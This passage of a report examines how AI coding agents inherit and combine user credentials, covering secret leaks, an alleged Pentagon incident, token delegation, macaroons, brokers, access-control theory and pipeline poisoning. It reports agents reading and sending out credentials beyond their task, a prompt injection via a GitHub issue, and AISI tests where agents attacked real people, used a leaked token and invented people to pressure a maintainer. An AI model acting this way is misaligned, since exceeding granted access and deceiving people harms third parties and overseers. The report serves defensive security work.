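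Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, and GitGuardian disagree about how the files became public. Cherny argued that people must have created the exposed copies by hand and uploaded them, because Claude Code sets Git, the program that tracks versions of a project, to ignore the file. But GitGuardian examined about 3,000 appearances and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the approval prompt produces, according to Infobae. The ignore instruction also doesn't follow a project to another laptop, because Claude Code puts it in the developer's personal Git settings, as GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* explains.

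The agent often took part in the upload. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the change to the file listed Claude as a co-author in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories. Records rarely distinguish the agent from the user, and these do only because the agent added a line to the description of the change. A developer can delete that line, so its absence doesn't show that a person worked alone.

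Two popular secret scanners each flagged only a little over half of the 1,122 files, and both missed 215 of them. Scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix on a cloud provider's keys, but a database password in the middle of a command can be any word.

These studies measure leaks, and they show that agents often handle the actual text of a user's passwords and keys, and that the harness can copy this text into places a reviewer might not think to check. They are not evidence that an agent used a credential for something its user did not want.

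### Access beyond the task

Two cases from the security company NordLayer show agents using inherited access during ordinary work. The cases come from NordLayer's own monitoring product, and TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes them without naming the companies involved.

In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file that held the access token it needed for GitLab, where the company kept its code. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. In each of 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to the outside company that ran the model. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without that file, it printed all the computer's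 environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords.

The task needed one token, and a reviewer who approved "review code changes" would hardly have included the human resources system in *A*. The assistant could probably have reached that system anyway, so this is amplification as defined above. TechRadar does not report that the assistant used the extra credentials or that anyone misused them. The harm may have been small, although the engineer's company would still have to replace every password in the file.

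In the other case, an employee wanted an assistant to fetch pages from Confluence, the company's documentation site, but the approved MCP connection seemed to block this. The employee asked whether a new API token, a key that lets programs use a service, would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it would. TechRadar summarizes this as the agent bypassing the restriction, but also reports that the employee suggested the token. The company had restricted one connection to Confluence, but employees could still create tokens that bypassed it, so the restriction did not limit what the agent could reach.

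### The Pentagon network case

The most serious allegation about an agent with a user's credentials, cited by Hegelich and colleagues, is that a contractor's agent ran for two months on an unclassified Pentagon network with administrative credentials. The magazine WIRED reported the incident on 29 October 2026 and said it happened earlier that year. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026), WIRED relied on unnamed sources, who said that the contractor worked for the consulting firm Accenture and used Claude Code on a personal account. The contractor reportedly gave the agent their own login details so that it could write code and start cloud servers, which let it skip the security checks in the normal login process. Hegelich and colleagues say the agent sent passwords and a network map to an outside website, but WIRED's sources said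 only that it appears to have done so.

Accenture told WIRED that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit". IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* notes that the company did not say who had investigated, or whether its denial covers the connection and the transfer of data. The Pentagon does not comment on the status of its networks.

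Some later accounts go beyond the evidence. TechRadar's *'It's 100 percent a national security threat'* describes the leak of login credentials as confirmed, but the other two accounts say only that it appears to have happened. NIST had previously flagged the website because of a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent, but IBTimes UK reports no public evidence that anyone exploited it here. No one has established that classified information was taken.

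If WIRED's sources are right, no one had to break any access control on the network. The contractor had administrative access and gave all of it to the agent, so a log that recorded only which account was used would have shown an authorised administrator at work. That could help explain why two months passed before anyone noticed, although public reports do not establish how the activity was eventually discovered. The story is better treated as an illustration of the risk than as proof of what agents do, because it rests on unnamed sources and Accenture disputes it.

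### Naming the agent as well as the user

OAuth has an extension called token exchange that can address the attribution problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued it in 2020 as RFC 8693. A program presents one token to an authorisation server, which is the service that issues tokens, and receives a different token in return. The standard distinguishes two results:

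- With impersonation, the new token identifies only Maya. The service that receives it cannot distinguish the agent from her, so the log is no better than before.
- With delegation, the new token identifies Maya as the subject, on whose behalf the request is made, and the agent as the actor, who is making it.

For delegation, the harness sends the authorisation server a token for Maya and another that identifies the agent. If the server's policy allows the combination, it issues a token with an extra field called `act`, the actor claim. The main contents might look like this:

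```
{
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": { "sub": "maya-coding-agent" },
  "scope": "source-code:read",
  "exp": 1794320100
}
```

The last two fields give the permitted operations and the expiry time. The service can now log both names, and the company can cancel the agent's access without locking Maya out. The service can also apply a separate rule to the agent. If *P*(Maya) is the set of permissions Maya holds and *P*(agent) the set the company is willing to let any agent use, a cautious service would allow only

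***P*(Maya) ∩ *P*(agent)**

RFC 8693 provides a way to state who is acting for a user, so a service can let a developer's agent read source code but not publish a release, even if the developer may do both. The RFC leaves such rules to the service. A service that ignores the actor claim will treat a delegated token much like an impersonating one.

The actor claim also cannot show where the instruction for an action came from. If a web page tricks the agent into reading customer records, the log will correctly record that the agent read them on Maya's behalf, just as it would if she had asked for them.

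SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to the NIST concept paper, recommends that each agent have a long-lived identity tied to its owner, hardware and software, and separately receive permissions that last for one task or session. The stable identity would let auditors trace actions to a responsible person or organisation, even as the permissions change many times a day. SpruceID, which makes digital identity software, also says that asking a person to approve a new OAuth connection for every interaction would slow agents down too much.

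### Shorter and narrower tokens

A service can limit a token by how long it lasts and what it covers. Suppose Maya has a personal access token that lasts 90 days and works on all 40 of the company's repositories. A crude measure of exposure multiplies the two:

**exposure = lifetime in hours × number of repositories**

This token's exposure is 90 days × 24 hours × 40 repositories = 86,400 repository-hours. A token that lasts 15 minutes and covers only the repository with the failing test has an exposure of 0.25 hours × 1 repository = 0.25 repository-hours, which is 345,600 times less. If a thief finds the 15-minute token in a chat transcript the next day, it will already have expired.

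The comparison is a little unfair, because an agent that works for longer than 15 minutes needs another token. An agent that works on one repository for eight hours a day, renewing its token each time it expires, uses 32 tokens a day and accumulates 720 repository-hours over 90 days. That is 120 times less than the original figure, but far more than 0.25. An attacker who controls the agent through a prompt injection also doesn't need to steal a token, because the harness will keep fetching new ones.

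The measure ignores what happens within the 15 minutes, which is more than enough time to copy a repository or delete its contents. Whoever copied the data keeps it after the token expires, and a malicious change can spread to every customer who installs the next release. The measure also counts read access the same as write access, and a practice project the same as the payment system. It leaves out access gained through a repository's contents, such as a database password forgotten in a file. It is useful for comparing how long and how widely stolen tokens of the same kind would work, but is little help in estimating the worst possible damage.

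Limiting a token to fewer repositories can still prevent leaks. In a 2025 attack that Ganesan describes, somebody posted a malicious issue, or problem report, in a public GitHub repository. An agent read it, followed its instructions and published the contents of private repositories. This worked because a single token covered every repository the user could reach. If the token had covered only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish, even if it had followed the same instructions.

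The difficult part is choosing the scope. Many services offer only broad scopes, like the general permission to send mail in Zhou and Zhang's example. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension allows much more precise descriptions of what a token permits, but the service has to support it, and someone has to know in advance what the task will need.

### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Normally a program has to go back to the authorisation server for a narrower token. Macaroons, a type of token that researchers at Google and two universities introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow them without contacting the server. The holder does this, which is called attenuation, by adding a condition called a caveat, such as "only the billing repository" or "only before 14:15". The service accepts a request only if it meets every caveat, so adding one can never expand what the token permits.

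The guarantee comes from the way a macaroon is signed. It uses a function called HMAC, which combines a key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right code for a new message, and the code does not reveal the key. The service has a secret key *K* and gives the token an identifier *id*. The signature then builds up one caveat at a time:

***s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)**
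***s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *caveat*₁)**
***s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *caveat*₂)**

The finished token contains the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. The agent can add a third caveat by using *s*₂ as the key for the next step. It cannot remove the second caveat, because it would need *s*₁, which it cannot work out from *s*₂. When the token comes back, the service repeats the calculation from *K* and checks that the result matches.

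Maya's harness could hold a broad macaroon and give the agent a copy limited to one repository for 15 minutes. Prompt injection could not widen that copy, because its limits do not depend on how the model behaves. But the limits apply only to that copy, so an agent that can read the file where the harness keeps the broad macaroon can use that one instead. An agent with two narrow tokens has the access of both. A thief can also use a narrowed macaroon until it expires, unless a caveat ties it to a particular machine or key. The harness can use only caveats that the service can check, so it cannot invent a condition like "only for fixing this test".

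### Keeping the secret away from the agent

A credential broker is a program that holds credentials, such as passwords, so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent sends the broker a request without a password. The broker checks the request against a policy, adds the password and sends the request to the service. The agent receives only the reply, so the password doesn't appear in the model's text, where a transcript or a saved approval could capture it. A broker would have kept the passwords in NordLayer's first case from reaching the outside AI company, if they had also been removed from the project's files and the environment variables.

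Some simpler arrangements protect secrets less well. Apiiro advises developers to refer to secrets through environment variables instead of typing them into commands. This keeps the secrets out of saved approval rules, because the rule contains only the variable's name. But the agent's commands still inherit the value, and NordLayer's assistant printed such values. A password vault that gives the agent a secret on request has the same weakness once the agent receives it.

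A broker hides the credential but does not by itself reduce what the agent can do with it. If the broker carries out every request, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can delete a repository through it as easily as if the agent had the password. The broker would then be a confused deputy, much like Tymshare's compiler. It needs its own rules about which requests to accept, and it must run where the agent cannot change them. The agent must also have no other way to reach the service. A broker that meets these conditions comes close to a reference monitor for that service and is a good place to record which requests came from the agent.

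Ganesan points out that the secrets behind a broker are still bearer tokens, so anyone who breaks into the broker can take them and use them elsewhere.

### Keys that cannot be copied

Many laptops and phones contain a secure chip that can create a key and sign messages with it without releasing the key. Passkeys, which many websites now offer in place of passwords, often use such a chip. The website sends a random challenge, the chip signs it, and the website checks the signature, so there is no shared password to steal. But using a passkey normally requires a person to touch a fingerprint reader or do something similar each time, so an agent working alone cannot use one.

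Ganesan proposes a version of this for agents. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, uses the secure chip to store a different key for each service. Before an agent can use a key, a person signs a mandate with an ordinary passkey. The mandate lists which services the agent may use, which actions it may take, when the permission expires and which actions need fresh approval. The harness, not the model, checks the network connection to determine which service a signature is for. If a malicious web page led the agent to contact an attacker's server, the agent would therefore have no key that works there.

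After the service accepts a signature, it uses an existing standard, DPoP, to issue a short-lived access token tied to the signing key. The agent must prove that it can use the key each time it uses the token, so a copied token is useless on its own. This would have hindered Shai-Hulud, a worm (a self-spreading program) that stole long-lived publishing tokens from developers and used them to insert itself into their software packages.

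The design also improves attribution. The authenticator signs a record of every request it approves or refuses. Each record includes a code calculated from the previous record, so removing one breaks the chain. These records cover only actions that need a credential. For edits to local files, the authenticator would have to rely on reports from the agent's own harness, and it labels them as harness-reported.

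A secure chip prevents someone from copying a key, but a program on the same computer can still ask the chip for a signature. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process made such a request. The authenticator would check whether it had launched the process itself, but anyone with administrative rights could defeat this software check. An agent manipulated by a prompt injection would also pass it, because it is still the agent that the user launched. The attacker could then do anything the mandate allows without fresh approval.

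Ganesan, who designed the system, expects it to block three of five past incidents and contain the other two, but nobody has built a full version or measured how well it works. For the riskiest actions, it relies on people to read each approval request carefully, and Ganesan says user studies are needed to find out whether they would. Claude Code's "don't ask again" button exists because developers grew tired of approving commands one by one.

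## Permitted actions that combine into wider access

Suppose Maya's company has dealt with stray credentials, and her agent holds only narrow tokens for things a reviewer approved one by one. The agent may still be able to do more than the reviewer expects, because two permissions together can allow effects that neither allows alone. Let *E*(*p*) be the set of effects that a permission *p* allows, and *E*(*p*, *q*) the effects that *p* and *q* allow together. Then

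***E*(*p*, *q*) ⊇ *E*(*p*) ∪ *E*(*q*)**

A reviewer who checks permissions one at a time finds only what each one allows on its own. Combined permissions often allow more, and finding that wider access takes much more work. For an agent with 40 permissions, the reviewer would have to consider 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three.

### Interpreters, outgoing data and build pipelines

An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that carries out instructions from a text file. If Maya's agent can write a file and run an interpreter, it can do anything a program can do under her account, unless a sandbox limits it further. For example, suppose a harness lets the agent edit project files and run Python but forbids `rm`, the command that deletes files. The agent can still delete files by writing and running a short Python program.

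Permission to run tests is often permission to run any code, because tests are programs and an agent that is also allowed to edit them can put any code in them. Maya's reviewer, who approved an agent to edit project files and run tests, probably meant to grant narrower access.

The harness could inspect each program before it runs, but no inspection can catch every harmful program without also blocking harmless ones. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study an agent that combines a fixed language model with a general-purpose computer. They prove that, given some dangerous program, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run that program or another that does the same thing. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, such an algorithm exists but may be far too slow to be useful. A sandbox doesn't need to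 predict what the agent will run, because it can block the deletion when the program attempts it.

Permission to read secrets is also risky when combined with permission to send data. To run the tests, Maya's agent may need to read a settings file that contains the database password. It may also need to post comments on a public issue tracker. Neither permission alone would let the agent leak the password, but with both it can post the password publicly.

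Ordinary policy software checks each request separately, so it has trouble with permitted actions that are risky only in combination. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, points out that a company may want to let an agent send data out unless it has already read something confidential. Software that keeps no memory of the session cannot apply that rule. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that even within a single request, tool permissions determine whether an agent may call a tool, but not which of the data it already has it may include in the call, or where that data may go. Closing these gaps requires tracking data from one step to the next.

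In July 2026 the security company Novee reported that agents leaked secrets in build workflows, where no person checks each step. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, and a later stage published the output by default. Each decision was acceptable alone, but together they exposed secrets. The account comes mainly from the Novee engineer who found the problems, although Anthropic, one of the three vendors whose agents he tested, paid him for his findings and fixed the problems.

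The third combination involves a build pipeline, an automatic process that tests, packages and releases software when developers submit a change. The pipeline usually runs on a separate server with its own credentials, but it takes its instructions from files that are often in the same repository as the code. An agent that can edit those files may be able to control what the pipeline does with its credentials without seeing them.

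### Asking whether a right can ever spread

In each of these cases, a reviewer would like to know whether the agent could ever obtain some particular access, by any sequence of permitted steps. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this question a precise form. They start with an access table like the one for Maya's company and add a fixed list of commands that can change it. Each command checks whether certain rights, their word for permissions, are in the table. If so, it makes one or more changes, such as adding or deleting a right, or creating or destroying a principal or resource. For example, this command lets the owner of a file share it:

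```
command SHARE_READ(owner, friend, file)
  if "own" is in the cell (owner, file)
  then enter "read" into the cell (friend, file)
```

A command leaks a right if it adds that right to a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands leaks it, and safe otherwise.

A leak in this sense isn't necessarily bad, since every owner who shares a file causes one. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted principals from the table before checking for leaks. Maya's company might remove its administrators, who can grant almost anything but are trusted not to, and then check what access the remaining principals could obtain among themselves.

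Harrison and colleagues' definition of a leak also covers access that lasts only a moment. In one example, a principal reads a file indirectly, through another principal that has permission to read it. The command gives the first principal the read right and immediately deletes it, so the permissions table looks the same before and after. They still count this as a leak, because in a real system the data could move between those two steps. Similarly, if an agent gets a pipeline to read a secret for it, a reviewer could check the agent's recorded permissions every day and never find a change.

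### Why no algorithm can always answer

Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every table and list of commands.

The proof shows that an access table can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. Each principal represents one cell of the tape. The rights it holds over itself record the symbol in that cell and, if the head is there, the machine's current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine, and can create a new principal when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm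 can decide safety for every access table.

Restricting the commands makes the question easier in some cases:

| What the commands may do | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Make any changes the model allows | No |
| Add and create, but never delete or destroy | No |
| Add, delete and destroy, but never create | Yes, but probably not in a practical time |
| Make only one change per command | Yes, but few real systems qualify |

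The second row comes from Purdue University's lecture notes *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, and the others come from the 1976 paper. Without creation, the table has a finite number of states, so an algorithm could in principle search them all. But a table with 10 principals, 100 files and 4 kinds of right has 4,000 entries that may each be present or absent, which gives 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, and it probably takes exponential time to solve. The last row excludes even creating a file and recording its owner, because that takes two changes.

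The ability to create new principals and resources therefore matters a great deal. An agent has this ability if it can open accounts, issue tokens or start other agents. Real computers can hold only a limited number of accounts, so the question is decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues note that this does not make it easy.

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li identified two errors in the 1976 paper. The first was in the proof for commands that make a single change, and they supplied a correct proof of the same result. The second was a flawed argument connecting the paper's general question, whether a right could leak anywhere in the table, to one about a particular resource. A reviewer is more likely to ask a specific question, such as whether a given agent could write to a given database. Tripunitara and Li proved that the question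 about a particular principal and resource is undecidable too.

### What undecidability means for a real agent

No tool can correctly determine for every set of permission rules whether an agent could get around them. A tool that checks for this must leave some cases unanswered, make mistakes, or accept only restricted kinds of rules.

Despite this result, a particular system can still be provably safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the result to one about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether some text has two possible readings, but designers can still prove that their own language has no such text, often by using a kind of grammar that is easy to test. A company can similarly restrict an agent. If neither the agent nor any program it can influence may change the access table, the table never changes, so the company doesn't need an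 algorithm to predict changes to it.

Analysing the table of access rights leaves out what the agent can do through other programs without changing the table. Harrison and colleagues deliberately modelled only who has which rights, not what programs do with them. If a reviewer's list of commands omits the fact that the pipeline runs files from the repository, the reviewer could correctly find the table safe while the agent reads the secrets through the pipeline.

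*SoK* (2025), a paper on trust and authorisation in agents, proves that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions for every possible input. The theorem is only about predicting what an agent will do, although the paper presents it as a failure of static permission sets. A reference monitor can refuse a forbidden action when the agent attempts it, without predicting it. A fixed set of permissions can still fail if permitted actions combine to produce a result nobody wanted, because the monitor then has no forbidden action to refuse.

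Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe together. If Maya's company proves that her agent cannot leak a password, the proof may no longer apply once a colleague's agent starts working in the same folder.

### The take-grant model

The take-grant model covers fewer systems than the 1976 model but gives an answer quickly. It represents a system as a graph, in which the points are principals and resources, and an arrow from one to another is labelled with the rights the first has over the second. Bishop, in *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, lists four rules for changing these rights:

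- **Take:** if X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right that Y has over something else.
- **Grant:** if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right that X has over something else.
- **Create:** X can create a new principal or resource and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up rights it has.

These rules are fixed, so they exclude the arbitrary commands that make the general question undecidable, though principals can still create as many new things as they want. X can obtain a right over Z only if X already has that right or a suitable chain of take and grant arrows connects X to a holder of the right. An algorithm can check this in linear time, so a graph twice as large takes about twice as long. In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned against relying on informal arguments, because simple protection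 rules can interact in very complicated ways.

The direction of an arrow is a good example. Suppose agent X can take rights from a helper agent Y, but Y has no rights over X. One might expect rights to move only from Y to X, but if both agents cooperate, Y can also get a right that X has over Z:

1. Y creates a new object, V, with take and grant rights over it.
2. X takes from Y the right to grant things to V.
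3. X grants V its right over Z.
4. Y takes that right from V.

In the take-grant model, Bishop calls a group of principals an "island" if they are connected by take or grant rights in either direction. Each member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. Giving a helper agent fewer rights than the main agent may therefore add little security if the two can pass access tokens through a shared file.

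Real attacks can also follow a chain of this kind. Hegelich and colleagues describe an October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The attackers compromised one developer's computer, then used an internal AI tool to reach two more engineers. They obtained a token for deploying software and from there got to the service that authorised payments. A list of the first developer's permissions would not have shown how far the attackers could get. Because humans planned this attack, it is not evidence that an agent would follow such a chain unprompted.

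### A coding agent and a build pipeline

Suppose Maya's agent has three rights and the company's pipeline has four different ones. An image here is a packaged copy of the software, ready to run on a server.

| Principal | Rights |
|---|---|
| Agent | read the repository, write to the repository, run the tests |
| Pipeline | read the secrets, publish an image, deploy to the servers, write to the production database |

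With only the rights in this table, the graph has no take or grant arrows, so the algorithm would correctly report that the agent cannot obtain any of the pipeline's rights.

But the pipeline runs code from the repository, and the agent can write to the repository. If the agent controls what the pipeline runs, it can direct everything the pipeline is able to do. To represent this, the reviewer adds a take arrow from the agent to the pipeline. The agent can then apply the take rule once for each of the pipeline's rights:

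1. take "read the secrets" from the pipeline
2. take "publish an image" from the pipeline
3. take "deploy to the servers" from the pipeline
4. take "write to the production database" from the pipeline

The agent now has seven rights: its own three and four others. If the company reviewed only the agent's own three, the other four are amplification.

In the model's terms, the agent has stolen these four rights, because it obtained them without any holder granting them. The term doesn't imply bad intent, but it does mean that a reviewer looking for the person who gave the agent access to the production database won't find one.

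GitHub's documentation supports the take arrow, at least for secrets in its pipelines, which it calls workflows. According to a copy of GitHub's *Encrypted secrets* archived in 2021, anyone allowed to edit a workflow file can use and read the secrets in that workflow. GitHub's *Secrets* adds that a workflow can read a secret only if someone explicitly includes it. This keeps secrets out of workflows that don't need them, but an agent that can edit the file can include another secret.

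The agent might not need to edit the workflow file. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1677 Poisoned Pipeline Execution* lists several ways to attack a pipeline, including a direct attack, which changes the pipeline's configuration file, and an indirect attack, which changes another file that the configuration refers to, such as a build script. A rule that protects only the configuration file therefore leaves the indirect route open.

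The non-profit MITRE lists this technique in ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of attack methods. MITRE's *Poisoned Pipeline Execution* suggests detecting it by looking for unusual workflow runs that come from outside copies of a repository, combined with signs such as suspicious text in the description of the change. These signs may not appear when an agent works in the company's own repository under Maya's account. An agent could also give the pipeline a harmful instruction by mistake while changing a build script to make a failing build pass.

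### Removing the route with a review

The company can remove the take arrow by requiring someone with a different account to review any change to the code that the pipeline runs. The agent can still propose a change, but it no longer decides what the pipeline does. No chain then connects the agent to the pipeline's rights, so the agent again has only three rights.

This works only if the review happens before the pipeline runs the code with its four rights. Many companies have a pipeline test each proposed change automatically, so it runs code that nobody has reviewed. They can do this safely with two pipelines, one that tests proposed changes without any of the four rights and another that has the rights but runs only approved code.

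The review also has to cover build scripts and any other code the pipeline runs, including tests. The agent must not control the reviewer's account. If it uses an approver's credentials, it can approve its own change, which restores the take arrow.

GitHub offers ways to limit the damage if a review fails. Customers can store a secret for a whole organisation, for one repository, or for one environment, such as the production servers. GitHub (2021) recommends giving each secret the narrowest scope that works. A company can also require a named reviewer's approval before a job receives the secrets for an environment.

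The graph cannot show whether the reviewer reads the change carefully. Treating the review as a barrier relies on the same kind of assumption as removing trusted principals from the table in the 1976 model. If a reviewer approves everything, the agent has all seven rights in practice, even though the graph shows three.

### Where the graph gives the wrong answer

The take rule can overstate what the agent gains, because it transfers a right in full, whereas a real pipeline may use that right only in a limited way. If the pipeline deploys software by sending a version number to a separate service that runs its own checks, an agent that controls the pipeline can deploy only versions that pass those checks. If the pipeline runs the tests in a sandbox with no network access and no secrets, control of the test code gives the agent none of the four rights.

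The reviewer can correct for this by splitting the pipeline into its separate steps, each with its own rights. If *P*ᵢ is the set of rights that step *i* can use, and the agent controls the code in steps 1 to *k*, the agent can reach

***A*₀ ∪ *P*₁ ∪ *P*₂ ∪ … ∪ *P*ₖ**

where *A*₀ is the agent's original three rights. For the pipeline in the example, which runs everything in one step, this gives seven. If the agent controls only a test step that has no rights of its own, it gives three.

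This more detailed graph can still understate the agent's access. The software that Maya's company releases presumably needs write access to the production database. If the agent's code becomes part of that software, that code will run with the same access once deployed, even if every step of the pipeline was properly confined. The deployed software therefore needs its own node in the graph, with a take arrow to it from whoever controls its code.

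Information can also reach the agent without any transfer of rights, and Bishop has separate rules for this. If the pipeline can read the secrets and write to a build log, and the agent can read the log, the agent may learn the secrets. The rules also cover an agent that reads a password and can post public comments, because anyone who can read the comments might learn the password. The rules identify only possible leaks, since the pipeline may never write a secret to its log. GitHub tries to remove secrets from logs automatically, and it advises against storing structured data as a secret because this can make removal less reliable.

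Drawing the graph is harder than running the linear-time algorithm on it, because the most important arrow in this example was not in anyone's list of permissions. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Purdue University, extends the model, applies it to an existing computer system, and concludes that it can be used to find security flaws. Such an analysis could help a company that already knows how its pipelines work, but it cannot reveal a connection that the reviewer left out of the graph.

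### Whether human developers have the same access

A developer who can edit the code that a pipeline runs can take the pipeline's rights, just as an agent can. Employees have also always been able to read a password and send it to somebody. The take-grant graph is the same for a person and an agent with the same permissions, so these combinations are not new. A rule that someone else must review pipeline code protects a company from its developers as well as its agents. But agents differ from developers in how quickly and how often they can combine permissions, and in how they can be held to account.

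Maya might need several days to understand an unfamiliar pipeline, and she may never have a reason to try. When a build fails, an agent can read the configuration and build scripts in minutes, then try several changes in the next hour. If the company's security staff check alerts once a day, they have some chance of stopping a person who is slowly working out what the pipeline can do, but they are more likely to learn what an agent did afterwards.

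How much time people have to intervene also depends on how they use the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, distinguishes levels of autonomy by what a person still has to approve. At level 3, the person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the agent plans, writes and tests a change without such approvals, and the person reviews only the finished result, which may be a proposed change or an application that is already running. A person at level 3 may approve each step without noticing what the steps do together, and a person at level 4 may not see the steps at all.

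The number of changes matters even if an agent is as careful as a person. Suppose, for illustration, that one change in 10,000 accidentally creates a harmful combination. A developer who makes 1,000 changes a year would create one about every ten years, while a company whose agents make 1,000 changes a day would create one about every ten days. Reviewers would also have far more changes to read and would probably read each one less carefully.

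Accountability is harder to maintain because an action can pass through several accounts. An employee who knows colleagues can trace a database change to her has a reason to be careful, and the company can ask her why she made it. The prospect of losing a job does not restrain an agent. Tallam notes that existing policy software often reduces a chain of delegation to a single account, usually the most recent one. In the pipeline example, the production database records that the pipeline made the change. An investigator would have to find out which code the pipeline was running, then search the repository's history for the account that submitted it. If the agent worked under Maya's account and left no mark of its own, that search would lead only to Maya.

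## When agents use access the task did not call for

An agent's permissions, credentials and routes through other programs determine what it could do, but they don't show how often agents use access that their task did not call for. Several AI companies and a government institute published evidence on this in 2026. Most of it comes from security tests in which the agent's job was to attack something, so it applies only loosely to coding tasks such as fixing a failing test.

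### Three ways to go outside a task

Accounts of these events often use a single word, such as "unsanctioned", for cases with quite different causes. Let *N* be the access a task needs and *G* the access somebody deliberately gave the agent. Let *O* be everything the agent can reach with the credentials and connections it started with, without getting around any control. An action outside the task then falls into one of three groups:

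| Name | Where the action lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Off-task use | in *G* but not in *N* | Maya's agent may publish releases, and publishes one while fixing a test |
| Access left open | in *O* but not in *G* | The company meant to block the customer database, but made a mistake in the network settings, and the agent queries it |
| Taken access | outside *O* | The database refuses the agent, which finds an administrator's password and uses that |

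Granting an agent less access prevents off-task use, and testing the controls finds access left open. Taken access calls for stronger controls and for keeping other people's keys out of the agent's reach. Off-task use counts as amplification only if the review overlooked the effect. Access left open and taken access almost always count, because a reviewer is unlikely to have listed effects that nobody meant to allow.

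A long run can include all three. The cases below are therefore sorted by the step that first took the agent outside its task.

### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *Incident Report* in August 2026. It describes a July test that compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Agents running on seven models made 122 attempts to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous activity.

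In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. All of them came from two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public view, and put attack code on a server that it opened to the internet, although the server setup did not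 work.

This case is off-task use because AISI had given the agents the internet connection for a different purpose. Some of them then used it to try to take access that nobody had given them, for example by using the GitHub token.

The table's rate of about one run in five is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would go out of bounds elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Later agents found and reused the accounts and instructions that agent left on GitHub, so the runs influenced each other.

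The test conditions also contributed to this behavior. Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without leaving the permitted area. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. The programmer Simon Willison finds the outcome entirely unsurprising, given an open connection and disabled classifiers. AISI accepts much of this criticism and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. But it reports that agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompts are only part of the explanation. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

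### The same behaviour in a simulation

AISI then built an evaluation around this kind of attack and ran it on OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. The agent again faced a difficult security challenge, with a record of failed attempts and an internet connection that seemed to be on incidentally. Other language models simulated the environment by producing the reply to every command. The scenario is closest to access left open, since nobody in it had decided that the agent should use the connection.

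Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, meaning it got malicious code into software that other people use. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The classifiers were off in these runs too.

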